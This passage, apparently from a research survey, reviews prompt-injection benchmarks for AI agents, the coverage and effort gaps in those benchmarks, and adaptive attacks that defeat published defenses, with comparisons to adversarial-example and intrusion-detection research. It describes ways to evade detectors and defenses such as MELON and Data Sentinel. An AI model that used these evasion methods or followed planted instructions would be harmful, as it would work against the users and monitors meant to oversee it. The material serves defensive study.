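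Some labels were impossible to assign. AgentDojo and IPIArena don't specify whether the system trusts the source of the planted text, and WASP and StepJack have the agent use general actions, such as clicking, that don't correspond to named tools. Some of the 19 gaps could therefore reflect missing information rather than missing attacks.

The labels also depend on conventions. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, so an attack that books a flight during a hotel task counts as unrelated, though they note that another application might reasonably draw the line elsewhere. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send money to a different account in a transfer that reveals one of the user's subscriptions. The human label was "unrelated", but a language model that Chang and colleagues tested as an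 automatic annotator labeled the attack "related" because both tasks involve a payment. A different convention would probably change the exact figure of 19, but the gaps are concentrated heavily enough in the second categories that this pattern would probably remain.

### Do the gaps matter?

An untested combination is a problem only if attacks of that kind can succeed where the tested ones fail. To check this, Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite with a randomly drawn attacker goal. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. They chose these three properties because the existing environment could support them. An automatic check for the requested labels accepted 35 variants on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

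They ran the original and rewritten cases on another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, without a defense and with four different ones. These were CaMeL, MELON, a detector built on the small language model DeBERTa, and PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads them. They also tested Meta SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections.

None of the original attacks succeeded in any configuration. The rewritten ones gave these results, with 95% confidence intervals that follow from the counts by Wilson's formula:

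| Configuration | Successful variants out of 40 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 7 | 17.5% | 9–32% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 2.5% | 0–13% |
| MELON | 8 | 20% | 10–35% |
| DeBERTa detector | 3 | 7.5% | 3–20% |
| PromptArmor | 3 | 7.5% | 3–20% |
| Meta SecAlign-70B | 7 | 17.5% | 9–32% |

The original cases were useless for comparing these defenses because even the undefended agent appeared secure on them, and no defended agent did better.

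Forty cases are enough to show that the variants were more successful. Without a defense, seven cases changed from failure to success and none did the reverse. If the rewriting had made no difference, the probability of all seven changing in the same direction would have been only 1 in 64. But forty cases are too few to rank most of the defenses. MELON's 20% is one attack more than the undefended agent's 17.5%, so it isn't evidence that MELON made the agent less secure. It does suggest that MELON gave little protection against these attacks, which makes sense because they were conditional and added no tool calls. CaMeL's advantage over no defense is larger, but is still only six attacks.

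The experiment can't show which property was responsible, because the rewriting changed all three at once. Separating their effects would require testing all eight combinations for each case, or 320 cases per configuration. The rewriting could also change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the check for success. Chang and colleagues therefore call the differences descriptive and don't claim to have isolated the effect of the labels.

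Some of the increase may have come from easier goals. One original goal in the paper's appendix is to email every file in the user's cloud storage to an outsider and then delete the sent message. In an illustration of how to turn this into a content-only attack, the agent only has to add a sentence with the attacker's contact address to its answer, which takes fewer steps and does less immediate harm. The original attack text in the same illustration also states only the goal, without the kind of persuasive template that made AgentDojo's attacks much more effective against GPT-4o. If the other original attacks were written the same way, some of them might also have succeeded with stronger wording.

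Chang and colleagues picked Luna partly because it resisted the attack in every original case, so its ASR could only stay the same or go up. They also tested two older models, running each case once. Without an added defense, the ASR rose from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on one model.

The DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor had the same ASR on the rewritten cases with Luna, but the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the detector. CaMeL had the lowest ASR, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks with it. This makes its ASR harder to interpret, because an attack on the content of a task usually can't succeed unless the agent gets far enough to produce that content. Some attacks may have failed because the agent didn't get that far, not because CaMeL recognized or contained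 them.

### The same attack by another route

None of the nine dimensions records the channel through which the planted text arrives, such as a web page, a PDF file or a stored memory. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026; a different Wang from the AgentPI author) tested whether the channel matters, using 950 agent runs with five models. The attacker wanted the agent to send a report to an outside address while also completing the user's task. Each injection carried a unique code so that Wang could track how far it got.

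For one model, DeepSeek Chat, the injection's success depended heavily on the channel. It succeeded in 0 of 24 runs when it was already in the agent's memory and in 8 of 8 when it arrived in a tool's output. The samples are small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Testing only one channel would have made the model look either perfectly secure or completely defenseless. The two Claude models in the study, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, resisted all 164 text injections in the main experiment.

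Wang also tested three defenses, individually and combined. One was a simple form of spotlighting that puts delimiters around text. Another scanned the agent's outgoing requests for signs of an attack, and the third searched for suspicious keywords whenever the agent wrote to memory. Each of these four setups failed on at least one channel, even though the attacker did not adapt to them. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the ASR was 100% under all four, both when the injection came in a tool's output and when one agent passed it to another through shared memory.

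Wang attributes the failures to a mismatch between the defense and the channel. This explanation is convincing for the scanner, which checked outgoing requests while the injection was in the incoming data. It is also convincing for the memory filter when the injection was already in memory before the agent started, since the filter checks only new writes.

The explanation is weaker for the other failures. Wang argues that spotlighting failed because it marked documents while the injection came through tool results, but elsewhere describes it as marking tool results. The memory filter failed when one agent wrote the injection to shared memory for another, which is where it should have worked. The filter did block every injection from a PDF file, with three to six runs per cell. Some of these defenses may just have been weak, and Wang acknowledges that they were lightweight approximations.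 All the scenarios used one type of task, summarizing a document and emailing the result.

The sample sizes are unclear too. Wang gives eight runs for each of the 16 combinations of defense, model and channel, but the reported total of 80 attacked runs with a defense allows only five for each.

The study is therefore better evidence that results vary by channel than for any particular explanation of why defenses fail. It also points to a gap in the audit's taxonomy. The channel can determine where a defense has to check for injections, which is one of the conditions Chang and colleagues set for a new dimension. They don't claim their nine dimensions are exhaustive, and they suggest two possible additions: the medium of the planted content (text, image or audio) and whether an injection spreads between agents.

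### What a coverage audit cannot show

A count of untested combinations gives every combination the same weight, whether attackers use it every day or nobody has ever tried it, and whether it leads to a misleading sentence or the theft of a user's files. Chang and colleagues also classified six publicly disclosed attacks. Together, these attacks include both categories of every dimension, so each category has occurred outside benchmarks, but six hand-picked cases can't show how often each one occurs.

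Data on how often injections occur has to come from outside the benchmarks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from a public web archive and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two more sources, which scan the internet for servers, brought the total to about 15,400.

Around 70% of these injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Most attacks in the benchmarks are visible, which seems to be the less common kind on the web. The injections were also less of a threat than the word "attack" suggests. Site operators had placed about 80% of those from the web archive, and many injections were meant to protect content or detect AI crawlers. When Khodayari and colleagues tried the injections on 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time.

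But we can't use this survey to estimate how common task tampering is. To search so many pages, Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and then checked the matches by hand. They report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the agent's task directly, but we would expect roughly that result from a search for override phrases, whatever else was on the web. A false refund policy contains no such phrase, so the search would miss it.

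An audit also can't establish that its own taxonomy is complete. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a partly overlapping audit, uses a very different taxonomy, based on 932 papers about attacks on language models. It sorts attacks by four targets and six techniques, in a grid of 24 cells. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and HarmBench (a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots) together cover at most six cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two, one for indirect injections that hijack tools and one for those that steal information.

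The most striking gap in this grid is service disruption, which none of the benchmarks covers with any technique. These attacks aim to waste the victim's time or money, and one published example made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as usual. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defense papers and found none that protects against such attacks. The audit by Chang and colleagues could not have identified this gap, because their taxonomy has no dimension for wasted resources. An attack that makes an agent ten times as expensive to run but still leads to the right answer would fall under "task preserved", the same category as an attack that steals a copy of a report. Conversely, Iyer and colleagues' grid does not record whether an attack is conditional or arrives in several pieces.

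Even with a fixed taxonomy, coverage depends on how one counts. The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. When Iyer and colleagues weighted each cell by the number of known attack types in it, coverage rose to about 80%, because the benchmarks cover the cells that researchers have studied most. They prefer the lower figure, arguing that the amount of research on an attack is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. That is a fair objection, but giving every cell the same weight doesn't measure danger either. Their taxonomy lists no known attack types in one of the six covered cells, stealing information through indirect injection, even though they place InjecAgent and AgentDojo there.

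## Earlier lessons from image classifiers and intrusion detection

Coverage gaps and effort gaps predate AI agents. Researchers who built defenses for image classifiers repeatedly found that the defenses failed against stronger versions of the attacks used to test them, and that a classifier that resisted one kind of attack could still be highly vulnerable to another. Around 2000, network security researchers had a related dispute over a large government test of intrusion detection systems.

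### The Lp threat model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In the best-known kind, the attacker takes an image that a classifier labels correctly and changes it so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it another label. A test needs a definition of "slightly", and most researchers use an $L_p$ norm, which measures the total size of a change $\delta$ and must stay below a limit $\varepsilon$:

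$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that $L_0$ is the number of changed pixels, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. Under the common $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, a pixel with brightness 120 on a scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other pixel can also change by up to 8.

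Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change that maximizes the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the classifier $f$ is about the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Most attacks do this with gradients. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD).

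*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so evaluators run an attack and report the share of images that the classifier still gets right. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that this is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Similarly, the attack success rate (ASR) measured for an agent is only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve.

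The definition is convenient. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so nobody has to check whether an attacked photo of a cat still shows a cat. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack, and two defenses tested at the same $\varepsilon$ can be compared directly.

### How one definition became the whole threat

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reported in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that well over fifty papers on defenses had followed the same rules by July 2018. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image from the dataset, may change it by up to $\varepsilon$, and wins if the model misclassifies the result. Many of these papers presented their work as security research. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, but found no compelling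 example.

Gilmer and colleagues found many attackers with more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream and will tolerate the changes. A spammer can compose an image from scratch and doesn't have to stay close to an original. The most common example in the literature was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that this attacker could knock the sign over instead, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

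The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but, for most images, counts as a large change in any $L_p$ norm. Two altered images can be equally far from the original in $L_2$ while one looks almost untouched and the other badly damaged.

This is a strong argument against treating $L_p$ robustness as security, but a weaker one against running the test. The pirate and the spammer could also make tiny changes to their images, so a classifier that fails on such changes isn't safe from them. Croce and colleagues describe $L_p$ robustness as necessary but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that there are good reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations.

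### Detectors that worked until the attacker knew about them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from seven papers, and defeated all ten. Six were much less effective than their authors had believed even under the narrow rules, against a strong attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

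Two of the detectors each used a neural network trained to recognize adversarial images. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner then added the detector to the attack's objective, so that it searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time against both detectors, with only about 10% more distortion than before.

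Neither case required a new search algorithm. The detectors had learned to recognize the output of a particular attack that was not designed to evade them, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties supposed to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to those examples.

### Obfuscated gradients

After gradient attacks became the standard test, new defenses appeared that seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning their design kept the attacker's gradients from pointing in a useful direction. Adversarial images that the classifier mislabeled still existed within the same limit, but the usual search could no longer find them.

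A defense can make gradients useless to an attacker in three ways. It may include a step that has no usable derivative. It may be random, so that a gradient from one run misleads the attacker on the next. Or its calculation may be so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

One example is thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so an attack that follows gradients gets no useful signal. The original paper reported 50% accuracy under attack when each pixel could change by up to about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the real classifier but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate gradients, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

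The thermometer encoding paper also tested the defense in combination with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images with their correct labels, and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined model had trained against a weak attack and so had not learned to resist a strong one. Using the weak attack had therefore made the defense less robust, as well as inflating its measured accuracy.

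They circumvented six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's own threat model. They also listed warning signs that an evaluator can check, such as an attack with full access to the model doing worse than one without it, or an attack with no limit on distortion sometimes failing. The thermometer paper's own results showed the first of these signs. Images made for a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the full-access attack had left it at 80%.

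A simple equivalent for agents would be a filter that deletes InjecAgent's fixed prefix. An attacker could evade it by making the same request in other words.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

The obvious remedy was to test defenses with adaptive attacks, and researchers quickly adopted it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended baseline model.

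They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to take an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense and run it without redesigning it for the new one, which made it effectively static.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied, but they chose papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate for all defenses. They did make the selection before they knew the results, and they reported every case. The teams behind twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team didn't reply.

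The re-evaluations from 2017 to 2020 all used changes that were small in an $L_p$ norm, as the original tests had, so they exposed an effort gap.

### Attacks outside the tested kind

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for a coverage gap by training classifiers against $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ changes and then testing them on six other attacks: $L_1$ changes, elastic warping, tampering with JPEG compression, and artificial fog, snow and textured noise. The attacker optimized each distortion, for instance by placing the fog where it would mislead the classifier most.

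Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each model with the best result from models trained against that very attack. For attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_k$, a model's score is

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the model at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the best specialized model at } \varepsilon_k}$$

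A score of 100 means that the model does as well as the specialists. These are the results for models trained against $L_\infty$ changes of increasing size:

| Training limit $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy without attack | $L_\infty$ score | Mean score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
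| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of attack also helped against the others up to a limit of 4. Beyond 8, it made the models more robust to $L_\infty$ changes but less robust, on average, to the other attacks. A developer who looked only at the $L_\infty$ results would choose a limit of 16 and get a model that did worse against the other six attacks than the one trained at 4.

Training against $L_2$ changes did better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. Training against $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. Models trained on a particular attack scored far higher on it, above 80. Kang and colleagues don't claim their six attacks are exhaustive, and a model that did well on all of them could still fail on a different one.

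In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker choose between two kinds of change to each image. A classifier trained on $L_\infty$ changes to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, was 71.0% accurate against such changes. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an $L_\infty$ and an $L_1$ change, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an $L_\infty$ change and a small rotation and shift. The average accuracies over the two kinds in each pair were 44.9% and 40.0%. As with a pooled ASR, averaging hid much of the accuracy loss an attacker could cause by choosing the more effective change for each image.

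Training on both kinds recovered most of the loss. Accuracy rose to 61.1% for the first pair and 65.7% for the second. The first pair could have reached at most 66.2% if the two defenses hadn't interfered with each other. But when an attacker applied a weaker rotation and weaker noise to the same image, accuracy for the second pair fell to 56.0%. Covering two kinds of attack separately didn't cover their combination, which is why the pairs of categories that Chang and colleagues counted for agents matter.

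Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some conflict between defenses is unavoidable in a simple setting. Suppose an input has one strong feature that usually matches the correct label and many weak features that each lean slightly toward it. An $L_\infty$ attacker can shift every feature a little, which is enough to reverse all the weak ones but not the strong one. An $L_1$ attacker can spend the whole budget on the strong feature but then can't do much to the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is open to the $L_1$ attacker, and one that relies on the weak features is open to the $L_\infty$ attacker. For suitable limits, every classifier $f$ has error rates $R$ such that

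$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R_{\infty}(f) + R_{1}(f)\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is no better than always guessing the same label. They caution that real data is far more complex, and the conflict in their CIFAR-10 experiments was much milder.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench fixed

The effort gap was easier to narrow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

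Part of the improvement was to remove accidental failures. If a classifier's raw scores are all multiplied by a large number, its decisions stay the same, but the gradients of the usual loss can round to zero, which stalls PGD. One of AutoAttack's PGD versions uses a loss unaffected by this scaling. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack.

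RobustBench turned this into a public leaderboard. Its maintainers run AutoAttack, accept stronger results from outside attackers, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The software also flags a model when the gradient-free attack does noticeably better than the others, which is one of the warning signs from Athalye and colleagues. One flagged model had 52.4% robust accuracy in its original paper and 18.5% under AutoAttack. The flag prompted a closer look, and simply restarting the gradient-free attack 30 times lowered accuracy to 7.4%.

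RobustBench scores defenses with an automatic test, which seems to conflict with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. It avoids the conflict by excluding defenses that automated attacks handle badly, namely those with zero gradients, randomness, or an optimization loop that runs for each input. Its scores are reliable partly because of this exclusion. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defenses often just make gradient attacks harder, but they accept that leaving them out may bias the leaderboard.

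Apart from a separate ranking for natural corruptions such as blur, RobustBench ranked models only on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes up to fixed sizes. Croce and colleagues warned that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, and they named adversarial patches, mixed norms and unseen perturbations as possible additions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covered 186 robust models in four tracks, all of which still had $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ limits.

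There has been real progress within those limits. In Bunzel's data, the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 $L_\infty$ track rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 75.28%. The model with the highest robust accuracy labels 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel complains that robustness papers rarely report this loss of accuracy, which is comparable to lost utility in an agent. Scores on this track also don't measure how a model handles rotated images.

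### The DARPA intrusion detection tests

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic or computer logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested several of these systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on simulated traffic for an Air Force base. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, published by McHugh in 2000, is a long critique of that project. McHugh knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation, and its flaws mattered more because other researchers were already using the data.

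One objection was to the mix of attacks. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 34 break-ins from outside, 99 attempts to disable a service, and 64 probes for weaknesses. Probes made up only about a fifth of the attacks, though they were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks. McHugh concluded that an overall detection rate from this mix was very unlikely to match performance in the field. The evaluators played down the overall rate, but the sponsor wanted one number to compare systems.

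Teams could also score well on the simulated network without getting better at recognizing attacks. Most attacks targeted a few machines, and participants could have learned this from the training data. Watching only those machines would have reduced a team's false alarms and perhaps raised its detection rate. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this, but noted that it would have been easy and apparently within the letter of the rules.

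He also doubted the false alarm rates, because the evaluators had published no evidence that the harmless traffic resembled real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of malformed data that looks suspicious. On four days he sampled, the simulated traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500.

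McHugh also criticized the attack taxonomy, which sorted attacks by the attacker's goal, such as disabling a service. That one category included attacks on low-level network software, on mail and web servers, and on a machine's table of running processes. McHugh argued that, for the purposes of detection, these attacks have almost nothing in common, so developers couldn't tell from a detection rate for the whole category what their systems were missing. He suggested grouping attacks by the layer of network software they exploit, because that determines what a detector has to monitor. Chang and colleagues similarly include a distinction in their taxonomy only if it makes a difference to defenses.

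McHugh also complained that the taxonomy took the attacker's intent for granted. A probe can be normal traffic between machines, and a detector may be unable to tell that it is hostile until something else happens. If evaluators label such traffic as an attack because of who sent it, they may penalize a system for missing intent that the traffic didn't reveal. Agent benchmarks have the same problem with an email that could come from a colleague or an impostor.

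McHugh worked from the public record, and much of his case is that validation was missing, not that the results were wrong. Under a heading that asked whether the artificial setting mattered, he answered "Perhaps and perhaps not." Researchers from Lincoln Laboratory later conceded the wider problem in a paper written jointly with the US standards institute NIST. *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Mell, Hu and colleagues, states that there was no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous method for testing these systems.

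### Where the comparison with agents fails

Text has no agreed measure of distance. Adding "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Attackers who write prompt injections also usually have no original text to stay close to. Like the spammers described by Gilmer and colleagues, they can write whatever serves their purpose.

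Coverage is harder to state for a test of an agent than for a test of an image classifier. A classifier test can specify its threat exactly, for example as every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, and the worst case within that set is well defined even if nobody can compute it. An agent test has to name categories of attack instead, and their boundaries depend on judgment.

Agents give the defender more options than image classifiers do. A classifier's only output is a label, so if an attack changes the label, the defense has failed. An agent acts through tools, so a system-level defense can block an unauthorized payment even when the model follows the planted instructions. The failures of image defenses are therefore a better guide to detectors and model training than to limits on an agent's actions.

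Automated attacks are also less reliable on language models. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and still have a valid image, but text consists of separate tokens, with no valid token halfway between two words. The attacker can use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. This may be part of why the gradient-guided search that Hofer and colleagues ran on Qwen3-4B did so much worse than rewriting by another language model. When a full-access attack on an image classifier does worse than one without gradients, that is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The same result can occur on a language model with no defense at all, so evaluators can't rely on it to catch a defense that only blocks the search. A low ASR from an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues used human attackers alongside automated search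 when they re-tested language model defenses in 2025.

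## What happens when attackers adapt to the defense

Most published attack success rates (ASRs) for agent defenses come from static attacks. To see how much protection remains against a stronger attacker, several research groups changed only a benchmark's attack text and kept its tasks, attacker goals and success checks. If the ASR rises, the benchmark had an effort gap.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacking 12 published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers reported ASRs close to zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

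### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

All the attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways: using the model's gradients to choose replacement words, training a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, running an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, and relying on people. For each defense, they used only the methods they expected to work. They used gradients against only one defense, which was designed to stop jailbreaks, because they consider gradient attacks unreliable on text.

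For the eight defenses they tested on AgentDojo, they ran the evolutionary search on 80 cases, with up to 800 queries to the defended agent per case. The search ASR is the share of cases in which the search found a text that worked. These are the results for two of the four models, with Gemini's utility measured without an attack:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success | GPT-5 Mini: static ASR | Search ASR |
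|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

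The eighth defense, Meta SecAlign, has no row because it is itself a model. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%.

The two prompt-level defenses barely protected Gemini. With spotlighting, the attacker needed a median of 14 queries instead of 13. Nasr and colleagues also measured a static attack success rate (ASR) of 1% for spotlighting, but they had combined it with Meta SecAlign, which alone had a static ASR of 5%. The search succeeded in 99% of cases against this combination.

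GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the paper's conclusion that prompt-level defenses offer no more robustness than an undefended model. Spotlighting lowered the search's attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Part of that drop could be luck, because the search's results vary a lot between runs and each case was run only once, but 28 percentage points is a large drop over 80 cases.

The detectors did somewhat better. PIGuard held the search's success rate to 71% on Gemini, but it also cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the texts that got past detectors looked like routine notes or office procedures. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such texts without also flagging many harmless ones.

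Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already shown how to fit an attack to a detector. Zhan, who also led the work on InjecAgent, took 100 cases from that benchmark and tested eight simple defenses on agents built from two small open models. The attacker had full access to both the agent and the defense. To get past a detector, the attack minimized a combined loss:

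$$\alpha\,L_{\text{agent}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and the second is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the attack alternated between improving one term and improving the other. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors in much the same way. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the optimized attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other.

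Adaptive attacks had an ASR above 50% against every defense that Zhan and colleagues tested. This doesn't tell us whether the defenses were worthless. The Llama agent had an ASR of 9% with no defense, but that was under the original attacks, so the two figures differ in both the defense and the attack. Isolating the effect of the defense requires an adaptive attack on the undefended agent, as in the first row of the table above.

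Two of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked rely on a secret. One of them, Data Sentinel, gives a detector model a hidden key to repeat while it reads suspicious text, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. Attacks trained by reinforcement learning got the detector to repeat the key and still redirected the main model to a different task, with over 80% accuracy.

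MELON reruns the agent with a secret neutral task in place of the user's. With no information about the defense, the search reached an attack success rate of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B by trying texts until some worked only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it soon produced injections that stay inactive during the neutral task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

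### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest on AgentDojo cases, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

The contestants and the automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each combining a defense with a model. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants succeeded in all 29, counting a scenario as broken if at least one contestant broke it.

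That comparison favors the humans, since it pits as many as several hundred people against a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people succeeded in fewer than the search did. The results show that the search missed attacks that existed in nearly a third of the scenarios, but not that a typical person is better than the search at finding attacks.

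The share of submissions that worked is a poor way to compare defenses because it depends on who was attacking and how persistently. Nasr and colleagues point out that participants ranged from experts to people who sent in the same text repeatedly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 28.8% without spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. Against GPT-5 with the Protect AI detector, successes were so rare that their share rounds to 0.0%.

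### A weaker attacker who sees only successes

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a less privileged attacker, who can write to a place the agent will read but doesn't know the user's request, the model or the defense. The attacker's only feedback is the number of attacks that succeed. For instance, someone trying to redirect payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive.

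The AutoDojo loop starts with a few existing attacks, including AgentDojo's "important message" template, and ranks them by how often they succeed. The framework gives the ranking to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests why some texts may have done better than others and what type of defense might be active, then writes one new text. The new text can improve on a leading attempt, combine two, or use a different style. The framework tests it on all the user tasks that would lead the agent to read it, counts the successes, and adds the result to the ranking. After six rounds, the framework returns the best new text.

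Similar loops are becoming common. *IterInject* (2026) starts with 27 attack strategies collected in public red-teaming, diagnoses each failure, and revises the strategies accordingly.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on 389 AgentDojo cases from banking, Slack and travel. They left out the office suite because the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's there. These are some of the results on GPT-4o-mini:

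| Defense | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
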